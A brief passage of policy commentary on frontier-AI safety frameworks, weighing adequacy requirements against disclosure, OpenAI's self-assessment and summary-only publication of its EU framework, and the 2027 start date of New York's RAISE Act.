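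Requiring a framework to be adequate goes further than requiring a developer to explain it, because a developer could openly describe a weaker research threshold and still have an inadequate framework. But adequacy is largely a matter of judgment, and OpenAI makes the first assessment itself. OpenAI also calls its published document a summary of its EU framework, so the public might not see every change to the full version.

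New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it was not in force when any of the revisions up to RSP 3.4 were made.
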